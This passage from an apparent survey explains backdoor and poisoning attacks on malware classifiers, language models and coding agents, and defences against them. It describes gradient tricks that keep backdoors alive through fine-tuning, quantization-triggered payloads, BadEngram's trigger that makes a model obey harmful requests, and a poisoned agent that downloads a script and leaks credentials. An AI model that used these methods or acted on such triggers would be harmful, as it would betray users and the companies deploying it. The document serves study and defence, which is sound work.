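| Severi's blended mark | Malware-like | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Values of a typical harmless file | Random | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Values of a typical harmless file | Malware-like | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Poisoning harmless files that resemble malware made the attack more effective with every method, probably because the classifier learns to rely more on the mark when a file's other features suggest malware.

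One of the new methods succeeded 99% of the time on the 2024 data, and the isolation forest removed only 10% of its poison. On the 2018 data, the method succeeded 79% of the time, and the isolation forest removed 1% of the poison. Spectral signatures and density clustering generally showed the same pattern, with marks made of rare values the easiest to find.

Utomo and colleagues changed only feature vectors, so nobody knows how many real programs would still work with these marks. They ran each experiment three times, and some success rates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points. They also report how much poison the filters removed, but not how well the attack worked on a classifier trained on the remaining data. That outcome is fairly predictable when a filter removes 100% or 1% of the poison, but less so for another of their methods, which lost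 29% of its poisoned files on the 2024 data.

### A filter that works in rounds

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the original attack, describe a stronger filter in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. They first group the files labeled harmless by their 16 most informative features. They assume that the largest group is clean, because an attacker wants to add as few files as possible, and train a classifier on that group and all the malware. The malware is safe to use because a clean-label attacker marks only harmless files.

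The filter then runs the classifier on the remaining groups, adds those with the smallest loss to the training set, retrains the classifier and repeats the process. Groups of poisoned files tend to stay out of the training set, because a classifier that has not learned the mark cannot easily classify them as harmless. In the most successful version, the filter also discards groups whose loss changes abnormally once the classifier has trained on them.

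On a 10% sample of EMBER, this reduced the success rate of conspicuous marks from 25–99%, depending on the poisoning rate, to 6–7%. The success rate of blended marks, which the isolation forest had missed, fell from 4–49% to less than 2%. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

The filtered classifiers wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless files. If a company's customers scanned a million harmless files a day, they would get at least 20,000 false alarms daily. The unfiltered LightGBM in the earlier study wrongly flagged only 1.1%, but it was trained on ten times as much data, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

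The researchers tried to save more data by keeping the suspicious files and replacing the values of their most important features. This caused fewer false alarms but protected the classifier poorly. With the blended mark at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack's success rate rose from 4% without any defence to 20% with this one.

They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the filter could make the poisoned files less likely to form a group by including some unimportant features in the mark. Such a mark would probably also be less effective. Utomo and colleagues did not test their newer marks against this filter, so it is unclear whether it would catch files that carry them.

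### A mark that protects one author's malware

A company can also examine the finished classifier instead of the training files. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested one such check, MNTD, on classifiers backdoored by the original attack with Severi's blended mark. MNTD is itself a classifier, trained on thousands of backdoored and clean models to tell them apart. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random backdoored classifier as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. MNTD scored 0.92, so it could usually recognise a backdoor whose poisoned files had largely escaped the training-data filters.

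Yang and colleagues thought the backdoor was easy to notice partly because it protected everybody's malware. A malware author has little reason to help other authors, so they designed a mark that meets two conditions:

F_b(τ(x)) = "harmless" if x is the author's own malware

F_b(τ(x)) = "malicious" if x is anyone else's malware

As before, τ adds the mark and F_b is the backdoored classifier. Programs by the same author usually share features, and the researchers' software searches for a mark that changes the verdict only when those features are also present. The name refers to how the mark and the author's usual features must fit together, like two pieces of a puzzle.

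The researchers used about 150,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families, or groups of related malicious programs. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data, about 100 harmless apps. For the ten families they tried to protect, between 74% and 98% of marked malware passed the classifier.

To make the attack more realistic, they then limited the mark to features they could produce by inserting code from real harmless apps. That code often changed other features too, and they included these side effects in the test. The table shows the share of marked malware that passed in each of the three families they studied most closely.

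| Protected family | Own malware, any features | Other malware, any features | Own malware, code from real apps | Other malware, code from real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |

The mark for Tencentprotect also protected about half of the other malware because the family's usual features are common in other families. With the mark for Cussul, another family, 66% of other authors' malware passed. Airpush had the lowest success rate, 74%, and the researchers suggest that its apps contain too many malicious features for a small mark to outweigh.

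MNTD did little better than guessing against these backdoors, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55 for the three families. It failed to detect even the backdoor with Cussul's mark, so a backdoor apparently doesn't need to be very selective to avoid detection by MNTD. The researchers suggest that a defender could examine one malware family at a time, but an attacker could then divide a family into smaller groups and give each its own mark.

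### Repairing a poisoned classifier

A company that suspects a backdoor may prefer to repair the classifier rather than retrain it from scratch, especially if it no longer has all the training data. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning on clean data equal to 10% of the training set would remove the backdoor from classifiers poisoned by the blended attack on EMBER. Ordinary fine-tuning and four variations of it all left the attack success rate above 99%.

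Their own method first trains a new network to imitate the average activity inside the suspect classifier. They suspect that the weights this training changes most support the backdoor. The method then fine-tunes the suspect classifier but, in some training rounds, pushes those weights in the opposite direction.

This reduced the success rate on EMBER to 15–18%, a large improvement but well above the "almost 0%" in the paper's abstract. For the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack on Android apps, the rate fell to 1–13%. Clean accuracy on EMBER dropped from about 99.0% to 96.5%, which would raise the number of mistakes on the 200,000 test files from about 2,000 to about 7,000. A security company would probably find that hard to accept.

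### Is the mark a backdoor or an evasion?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an unpoisoned classifier on the marked EMBER malware, and it let almost 90% through. The mark consists of features and values that already count as evidence of harmlessness, so it can fool a classifier that was never poisoned. If about 90% of the marked malware would have passed anyway, poisoning accounts for only about a tenth of the apparent success. In that case, the mark was mainly an evasion attack, similar to the universal one that worked on Cylance's detector.

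This also changes what their repair result means. The repaired classifier let through 15% to 18% of marked malware, far less than the unpoisoned classifier did, so the repair method must have done more than remove the backdoor. It may have made the classifier more likely to flag files in general, which would fit the loss of clean accuracy.

Other experiments show a clearer effect of poisoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack, none of the marked malware passed without poisoning. Utomo and colleagues counted a success only when a clean classifier detected the marked file and the poisoned one did not, so their high success rates exclude files that would have evaded detection without poisoning. The 2020 study counted malware that the classifier had "previously correctly recognized", but it is unclear whether the classifier had to recognise a file before or after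 it was marked. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues excluded one attack on a network-traffic classifier from their evaluation because its mark worked without poisoning.

An attacker can evade an untampered classifier by working from the finished product, without influencing its training. A poisoner has to submit files in advance, wait for a company to train on them, and risk leaving thousands of suspicious files in the company's archive. In return, one set of files might affect every company that uses the feed, and the mark can help many later malicious programs avoid detection. But if a mark already works 90% of the time without poisoning, few attackers would have a reason to risk poisoning.

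Whether a mark relies on a backdoor or also fools classifiers trained on clean data matters to defenders because the remedies differ. A company can remove a backdoor by deleting the poisoned files and retraining, but the new classifier would still be vulnerable to a mark that fools classifiers trained on clean data.

### Malware changes over time

Malware authors keep changing their programs, so classifiers become less accurate unless companies retrain them on recent files. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data. It may also weaken an existing backdoor, for instance if the company drops old files or changes the features the classifier uses.

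The experiments provide little evidence about how these effects balance out. Yang and colleagues divided their apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date, to keep changes in malware from affecting the results. They did test the case where a company already has unmarked samples of the protected family. With about two-thirds of the family's samples in the training data, correctly labeled as malicious, at least 88% of its marked malware still passed. But all of that malware came from the same two years, so the result does not show how the mark would work on a later generation of the family.

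In these studies, only Utomo and colleagues compared older and newer files, using one dataset from 2018 and one from 2024. When they poisoned random harmless files, success rates ranged from 6% to 78% on the 2018 data and from 3% to 17% on the 2024 data. The age of the software may not explain this difference, because the 2024 dataset was also larger, had more features and contained only 64-bit Windows programs. The difference mostly disappeared when they poisoned malware-like files. They also trained a separate classifier on each dataset, so the comparison does not show whether a backdoor planted in 2018 would still work on malware from 2024.

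### Has anyone poisoned a real malware feed?

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a case titled "VirusTotal Poisoning 2020". Severi and colleagues cite it in their 2024 paper as a sign of growing awareness that attackers can interfere with training. They do not describe the case as a backdoor or name any classifier it affected.

None of the five studies reports finding a backdoor in a commercial malware classifier. The researchers poisoned their own copies of public datasets and trained their own classifiers, so their results show that the attack is technically possible but don't show that criminals use it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because every classifier misses some malware, and a company that finds a missed file can usually explain it as an ordinary error.

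Strange submissions to a feed would not prove that a classifier has a backdoor either, since the company may filter them out or the classifier may not learn from them. To confirm a backdoor, investigators would need to find the same mark on harmless training files and on malware that the classifier passed. They would then need to retrain the classifier without the marked training files and check that it catches the malware.

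## Backdoors added after training

The attacks on malware classifiers left marked files in the training data, where an investigator could look for them. An attacker can instead tamper with the model later. After training, somebody copies the weights, a user adapts them to a task, software compresses them and compiles them for a particular chip, and the chip runs the result. An attacker can add a backdoor at any of these steps, and a test run before that step cannot find it.

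### Poisoned weights that survive fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes altered weights has to expect users to fine-tune them, which may erase the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied how a backdoor could survive this. The researchers altered BERT, a language model that many developers used as a starting point for text classifiers. They then fine-tuned it on clean data, as a user would, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a rare, meaningless keyword meant to make the model classify a negative sentence as positive.

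Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the user's loss. Its effect on the backdoor depends on two gradients, which are lists of how steeply a loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Let g_B be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works, and g_F the gradient of the user's loss. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

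−η (g_B · g_F)

The dot multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Suppose the model has only two weights, with g_B = (1, 2) and g_F = (2, −3). The product is 2 − 6 = −4, so with η = 0.01 the backdoor's loss rises by 0.04 and the backdoor gets weaker. If the product were positive, the user's training would strengthen the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised negative products while training the backdoor.

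They compared this method with simple poisoning, which ignores the later fine-tuning. They also varied what the attacker knew. In one case the attacker had the user's dataset, and in the others the attacker had only reviews from elsewhere.

| Data the attacker used | Simple poisoning: success | Simple poisoning: clean accuracy | With the penalty: success | With the penalty: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
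| The user's own dataset | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 93.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 83.1% | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| Yelp business reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Amazon product reviews | 100% | 91.4% | 100% | 92.2% |

A model without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 92.9% and misclassified 4.2% of the negative sentences containing the keyword. Simple poisoning survived fine-tuning in three of the four cases, so the penalty was essential only with the IMDb data. In the other three, the penalty mainly helped preserve clean accuracy, which fell by one to two points with simple poisoning and by less than one point with the penalty.

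The keyword has to be rare, or correctly labeled examples in the user's own data would overwrite the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that a single trigger worked less well in long texts. Inserting one between every ten words brought the success rate back to about the level for short texts, but a reader would easily notice a nonsense word in every line of an email. The study also observed that ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers of a language model, so a backdoor in the earlier layers is more likely to survive. The traffic-sign backdoor similarly survived the move to Swedish signs because the user had left the earlier layers unchanged.

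Comparing the downloaded file with the original publisher's copy would reveal the tampering, but this requires a clean original, which doesn't exist if the publisher is the attacker.

### BadEngram and the model's memory

An attacker may not need to train the model to add a backdoor. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that put a backdoor into a 200-class image classifier in 73.3 milliseconds, without using any data. An attacker can also change only part of the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *BadEngram* with a component that has only recently appeared in large language models.

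The component is a memory made of large tables of learned values. A short run of word pieces determines which entries the model looks up, and the same run always leads to the same entries. If h is the model's internal state at some point in the text and e is the retrieved entry, the memory changes the state to roughly

h + α·W·e

The weights W convert the entry into a form that the rest of the model can use. The gate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the result to add, depending on the context. (The formula leaves out a step that mixes in the results for neighbouring word pieces.) A trigger phrase makes the model retrieve particular entries, and an attacker can change either those entries or the weights that process them.

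The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, first tested this on a small model with 14.2 million weights, trained to choose one of five tools. The trigger produced the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the same inputs without it. The success rate fell to 0.15% when they left the trigger in the text but replaced the retrieved values with those of the clean model, and to 0.32% when they closed the gates over the trigger. Feeding the altered memory's output into the clean model brought the rate back to 96.6%, so in this small model the whole backdoor was in the memory.

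The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026 with 176 billion weights. Fogel and colleagues left its memory table untouched and changed only the 32.8 million weights that process the retrieved values, or 0.019% of the model. The payload was to obey harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. They trained one backdoored version for each of two standard collections of such requests.

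| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

All the requests were worded to get around a model's refusals, but the original model still refused or deflected nearly all of them, so the wording alone does not explain the result. The backdoor failed on about half of the HarmBench requests, though a different trigger phrase raised the success rate there to 67.0%. On 100 harmless factual questions, the AdvBench version answered 84 correctly and the original model 87, a difference too small to alert anyone.

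A buyer who compared only the main part of the model, or only the memory table, with the original would find no change. The check has to cover every file that contains weights. Fogel and colleagues built a program that does this by comparing the files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. But it would also accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed the list.

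Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend confirming a model's origin before testing its behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A valid signature identifies the file but doesn't show what the model does when someone types the trigger. If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

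### Backdoors in the architecture

Replacing all the weights would remove any backdoor stored in them, but not one built into the architecture, which specifies the calculations the network performs and their order. An attacker can add a route through the network that responds to the trigger regardless of the trained weights.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether backdoors survive when a network is retrained from scratch on a different dataset, in this case photographs of faces. It compared its architectural backdoor with BadNets and with a backdoor made by editing weights by hand, training each model 50 times. After retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and hand-edited networks no more than it affected networks that had never had a backdoor. In the networks with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level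 of random guessing. Without the trigger, their accuracy was modestly lower than normal.

The payload in this experiment was crude, because it made the network useless on triggered images but didn't let the attacker choose the answer. But the backdoor's persistence is a serious problem for anyone who downloads a network design and trains it on trusted data. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that backdoors hidden in a network's individual operations also survived full retraining in experiments with CIFAR-10. It adds that no mainstream benchmark yet includes detailed labels for malicious parts of an architecture, which makes it hard to measure how completely a repair has removed them.

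Here the buyer should inspect the model's architecture as well as its weights. Inspecting the architecture is more promising than reading the weights, because it is a list of operations that an engineer can compare with the published design. The comparison is harder for a new architecture, where an unfamiliar branch may have a legitimate purpose.

### Backdoors in the compiler

A compiler, the program that translates a model into machine code for a particular processor, can insert a backdoor even when the model's design and weights contain none. *ImpNet* (2022) describes such an attack. The trigger is a hard-to-notice pattern of repetitions that can be hidden in images or text. The attack succeeded 100% of the time and had no effect on clean inputs.

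In this attack the backdoor exists only in the compiled code, so the training data, architecture and weights can all pass inspection. The researchers concluded that defenders could find the backdoor only by examining the compiled code, and that this would be difficult without a trustworthy record of where the code came from.

A buyer could run the original and compiled models on the same inputs and compare the answers. The answers would differ only on an input with the trigger, which a tester would be very unlikely to find by chance. Unlike testing a single model, the comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the tester could use millions of unlabeled inputs. It would work better against a careless backdoor that also reacts to ordinary inputs.

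The attacker has to control the compiler or get the buyer to use an altered copy, which is much harder than publishing a model. But one altered compiler could add a backdoor to every model it compiles.

### BadBone and customized image models

Some backdoors are in the weights from the start but have no effect until the user takes a further step, such as adapting the model to a new task. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one that depends on prompt learning, which adapts an image classifier with little compute and without changing its weights. The user trains a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, and adds it to every image. The user also reassigns the classifier's outputs, so that one that stood for another kind of object now stands for, say, "automobile". With the right border, the unchanged classifier can do the new task.

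The attacker supplies the classifier but never sees the user's border, so the researchers trained their own borders on similar data and trained the backdoor to work with them. Their trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. The table gives results for one network design, ResNet50, after the simulated user had trained a new border.

| Task | Success, clean network | Success, backdoored network | Clean accuracy, clean network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network |
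|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

Before adaptation, the same kind of trigger produced the attacker's output for only 0.10% of images, the same rate as in a clean network. This rate was measured on ImageNet, the network's original task, not on the tasks in the table, so the two success rates don't compare the same images before and after adaptation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test images, so a perfect classifier would also choose any one class 0.10% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the square had no effect before adaptation.

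The backdoored network was also much better at the user's task than the clean one, because preparing the attack involved training it on images from the same dataset. A user comparing several classifiers might well choose the backdoored one. When the researchers prepared the attack with a different collection of similar images and another network design, the advantage disappeared, but the trigger still worked 97.6% of the time. When they used photographs of faces, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but the adapted network classified only 11.5% of everyday objects correctly, too few for anyone to deploy it. The attacker therefore needs a fairly good idea of what the user plans to do with the network. The attack also requires the user to follow the attacker's instructions for reassigning the outputs.

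The one warning sign before adaptation was the backdoored ResNet50's lower score on ImageNet, 72.0% compared with 76.2% for the original. Yang and colleagues consider the scores comparable, but a buyer who looked up the published figure would have reason to ask about the difference.

The buyer needs to test the adapted model, including the border, because the downloaded model behaves normally even when the trigger is present. Even this test may miss the backdoor. In the paper, the researchers ran three detection tools on adapted models, and two of them rated all six backdoored models as clean. This differs from the account in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, which suggests that security scans passed the model because they ran before the backdoor became active.

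### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Ordinary fine-tuning can serve the same purpose as the visual prompt. An attacker can start from weights on which the trigger does nothing and rely on the user's training to complete the backdoor. This is possible because, under the approximation from the BERT attack, each step of the user's training lowers the backdoor's loss when g_B · g_F is positive. Kurita and colleagues instead used this effect to preserve a backdoor that already worked, so someone who knew the keyword could have found the backdoor in the published weights once they were set up as a classifier.

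*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reviews several attacks of this kind. One, Hibernated Backdoor, aligns the gradients of the normal and malicious tasks. Another, Finetuning-Activated Backdoor, adjusts the published weights so that the malicious behaviour appears after fine-tuning.

The attacker has to predict training that someone else will do later. According to *Poison-then-Hide*, the earlier attacks depend on restrictive assumptions, for example that the user's data will resemble the data the attacker prepared for, or that the user will leave some layers unchanged. A user who retrains every layer on very different data may never complete the backdoor. This offers little protection to a company that fine-tunes a general model on a predictable task, such as answering customers' questions. The company should repeat its security tests after fine-tuning, because the results for the downloaded file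 do not apply to the fine-tuned model.

### Backdoors that compression switches on

Many users who download a large language model quantize it, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a cheaper computer. If the compressed format keeps only multiples of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A model has millions or billions of weights, so a vast number of full-precision models, which do not all behave alike, turn into the same compressed model.

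*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes an attack that uses the rounding of weights when a model is compressed. The attacker starts with a malicious model and trains the malicious behaviour out of it, while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The published model passes its tests and may score well on benchmarks. When a user compresses it, the rounding restores the malicious behaviour. In one example, the compressed model inserts advertising for a particular brand into its answers.

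The idea of activating an attack through compression came from work on smaller networks. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) considered several goals for the attacker, including making the compressed model useless and activating an ordinary backdoor that still needs a trigger in the input. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) points out that attacks on language models often need no such trigger, because compression alone produces the harmful behaviour. This stretches the definition of a backdoor, since the user's compression of the model, rather than a property of the input, activates the payload.

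Using compression as the trigger makes a backdoor easier to find, if somebody tests the compressed model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studied translation models for military use that confused friend and foe. The researchers measured no such errors at full precision, but after compression the models swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. Other models or compression methods may give lower rates. Anyone who translated a few dozen relevant sentences with the compressed model would notice the errors, but a buyer who assumed that compression would only slightly reduce accuracy and tested only the full-precision model would miss them. The researchers recommend including the final deployed configuration in any safety certification.

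Choosing an unusual compression method offers some protection because attackers typically prepare for particular methods, but that protection is shrinking. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that earlier attacks already work with several of the methods people use in practice. Other attacks tamper with the compression tool, so the downloaded model itself can be free of backdoors. The paper's own attack uses only an adapter, the kind of small add-on file that Lelle poisoned. The attacker leaves the main model unchanged and does not know which compression settings the user will choose. A signature on the main model would therefore still be valid, and the buyer would have to test the model, adapter and compression settings together.

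### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

In all these attacks, the complete backdoor ends up in software, even if only in compiled code. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. Earlier hardware attacks needed circuits that could recognise a pattern in the input or in the network's activity, and such circuits can take up noticeable space on a chip. A neural network is already good at recognising patterns, so the researchers left that task to the model.

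The researchers altered at most three neurons so that they produced unusually high values when the trigger, a small square, appeared in the image. These values did not affect the rest of the model, which still classified the image correctly. On the altered chip, one small circuit checked a few bits of the neurons' output. When the values were high enough, a second circuit raised the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

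The researchers tested the attack on four image datasets. Without the altered hardware, the models assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class. With it, the one-neuron version succeeded every time and the three-neuron version 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points, and by less than one in some cases.

Testing the model file cannot reveal the payload because the file does not contain it. The researchers also tried to clean the one-neuron models by fine-tuning them on correctly labeled images that included the trigger, but the attack still worked every time on the altered chip. The models were already classifying those images correctly, so fine-tuning had little error to correct by changing the neurons involved. Under the formal definition, the backdoored function F_b is the model and chip together.

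A buyer who trains their own model is also at risk. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the buyer sends a clean model to a dishonest chip manufacturer, which alters both the weights and the circuits. The researchers consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from the finished device and compare them with the originals, so the buyer can only test the running device through its inputs and outputs. Two detection methods that work this way did little better than guessing.

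The attack applies only to specialised chips, such as those in cars and small connected devices. The researchers excluded ordinary processors and graphics cards. They used chip-design software to estimate the added circuits' size and power use. The circuits took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area. They increased power use by up to 3.4% on one very compact design and by no more than 0.05% on the other two. The paper calls the circuits undetectable, but the researchers did not try any hardware tests. They argued that normal manufacturing variation would hide such small differences, which is plausible for the area but less certain for a 3.4% rise in power.

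Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, is less pessimistic in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. He says an effective defence could combine searching the manufactured chip for malicious circuits with monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. He also expects the method to extend to language models on specialised chips, which his group is now studying.

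Monitoring would have to continue for as long as the device is in use, because the circuits could include a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until the chip has processed a set number of inputs. Even a tester who happened to use the right trigger might do so too early and miss the backdoor.

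## How backdoored models reach their users

Many people can modify or copy an open-weight model before it ends up in a finished product. For example, a developer might publish a general model, and a hobbyist might train an adapter that improves its programming. Someone else merges the adapter into the model, a third person compresses the result to fit on a laptop, and a fourth uploads a copy under another account. A software company then downloads that copy and builds a programming assistant on it. Any of these people could have added a backdoor, and the company may not know who most of them are.

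### What the next user can check

| Step | Who could add a backdoor | What the next user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | The developer, an employee, or an intruder in the developer's systems | Whether the file is the one the developer published |
| Fine-tune | The person who trained it, or whoever supplied the data | How the weights differ from the original |
| Adapter | The person who trained it | How the model behaves with and without it |
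| Merged model | The person who merged it, or the maker of any part | Whether merging the same parts again gives the same file |
| Compressed copy | The person who compressed it, or the maker of the tool | Whether compressing the original again gives the same file |
| Re-upload | The uploader, or anyone who takes over the account | Whether the hash matches the file it claims to copy |
| Product | The company's staff, or an intruder in its storage | Usually only how the product behaves |

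Most of these checks need the files from the step before, and a user who has only the last copy can't do them. Even with the earlier files, the result can be hard to interpret. To merge an adapter, software adds the adapter's changes ΔW to the model's weights W:

W′ = W + ΔW

If a weight was 0.50 and the change is 0.02, the merged file contains 0.52. Someone with the original can subtract it and recover the 0.02, but can't tell from that number whether the training was on programming or on a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* mentions two excuses an attacker might give for the differences, small improvements and the rounding that comes with compression. A user could test the second excuse by compressing the original with the same tool and settings.

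A company that trains its own model still has to protect the stored file. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft recommends comparing a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. This can reveal edits like these because they make large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly. A backdoor trained through an adapter would probably not stand out in the same way, because it also comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

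### Copies that are supposed to differ

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub. That total includes both originals and derivatives, but there are better figures for one kind of derivative, the "abliterated" model, from which someone has removed the ability to refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, report that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names and that some have been downloaded millions of times. The creator of Heretic, a tool for making such models, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total, according to *FT*, The Insider's Russian summary of the newspaper's investigation.

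Individuals upload most abliterated models, as Harabor and colleagues note. Removing a model's refusals changes its weights, so a user who compares an abliterated copy with the original will always find differences, and has to decide whether the removal accounts for all of them. Any fine-tune poses the same problem, but many users want an abliterated model because the original developer would not supply one, so they can't go back to the developer for a trusted version.

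### ProjectDiscovery's experiment

In *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated one such copy inside a programming tool. The copy was a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion weights. Despite the title, the researchers started from the ordinary Qwen model rather than an abliterated one. They chose it because it could already call tools, such as by asking the surrounding software to open a file or run a command, so the training only had to redirect that ability.

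The researchers trained an adapter on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. The examples used the real standing instructions and 11 tools of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent. The trigger was an unusual phrase in the user's request, and the payload was a command that downloaded and ran a script from an address the researchers controlled. They then merged the adapter into the model. At two bytes per weight, the merged model is about 15 GB, the same as the original, so its size doesn't reveal the backdoor.

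In their tests, the model issued the malicious command in response to all 50 requests with the trigger and chose the correct tool for all 50 without it. When they connected it to Codex and used the trigger, the script sent out the credentials of a test project. Training this model took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $8. The whole project, including experiments on a smaller model, cost less than $50.

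The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, needed fewer poisoned examples. With 15 out of 1,500, the trigger worked 75% to 98% of the time over three training runs, and the model still chose the correct tool for 99% to 100% of ordinary requests. ProjectDiscovery relates these low numbers to Anthropic's finding that the number of poisoned samples needed stays roughly constant as models grow. But the larger model's 125 examples are more than eight times as many. The larger model also had a harder task, with 11 tools instead of two and much longer instructions, so the two experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of the task.

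Fifty ordinary requests are also too few to rule out occasional false activations. A model that ran the malicious command in response to 2% of ordinary requests would still have about a 36% chance of passing the test. The accuracy figure covers only the choice of tool. It doesn't measure whether the model's code got worse or whether its scores on general benchmarks fell, as the *Sleeper Cell* model's did. These measurements also don't show whether the backdoor would survive if the next person in the chain compressed the model or fine-tuned it again.

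In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that ProjectDiscovery also found the backdoor was concentrated in the later layers. The adapter had about 43 million weights, equal to 0.6% of the model. Cancelling the changes in the later layers reduced the success rate only from 100% to 77%, so the other layers could still produce the payload most of the time.

The model contained only the address of the script. Whoever controls the address can replace the script months after a company has installed the model, so the company could not predict what the script will do even if it fully understood the model's weights. But the attacker also depends on the download, which fails if the website removes the script or the company's network blocks the connection.

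Chaos Labs took a similar approach in its demonstration with the meeting-summary trigger. It merged an adapter into a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights and connected the model to unmodified agent software. Because Chaos Labs reported no success rates, the demonstration is much weaker evidence of reliability than ProjectDiscovery's test, but it does support the claim that the work is quick.

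### Look-alike names and abandoned accounts

An attacker also has to get somebody to choose the backdoored copy. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded it under the misleading account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". On a standard test of how well models recognise toxic language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

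PoisonGPT was closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, because it changed the answer to one question and had no trigger that an attacker could reuse on other inputs. Its payload was a false sentence, while ProjectDiscovery's model made software run a command. PoisonGPT does illustrate distribution, since a person or program that used the wrong name would have received the altered file. In 2026, the podcast AI Security Ops reported that a model under a look-alike OpenAI name had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list.

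Checking the spelling of a model's name doesn't protect users if an attacker controls the real name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that after an owner deleted an account, somebody else could register the same name and recreate the model's old address. Software that still used the address would then download the new owner's file. The researchers demonstrated this with models listed in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues. They gained access to the systems running the models through program code in the files, not through the weights, but an attacker could distribute a backdoored model the same way.

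Both attacks depend on users who trust a name without checking what it refers to. A company can protect itself from account reuse by keeping its own copy of the model or by requesting an exact version, identified by its hash. The account's new owner can't upload a different file with the same hash. But if the company gets the hash from the impostor's page, a match shows only that the impostor's file arrived intact.

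### Why file scanners miss a backdoor in the weights

Hubs and companies scan model files for malicious code. This is essential for some formats, such as Pickle, a common format that can run code when a file is loaded. A scanner can read a Pickle file's instructions without running them and look for signs of malware, such as an instruction to open a network connection. It may miss well-disguised code, and researchers at F5 Labs, part of a network security company, warn against treating such scans as a guarantee of safety, according to Help Net Security.

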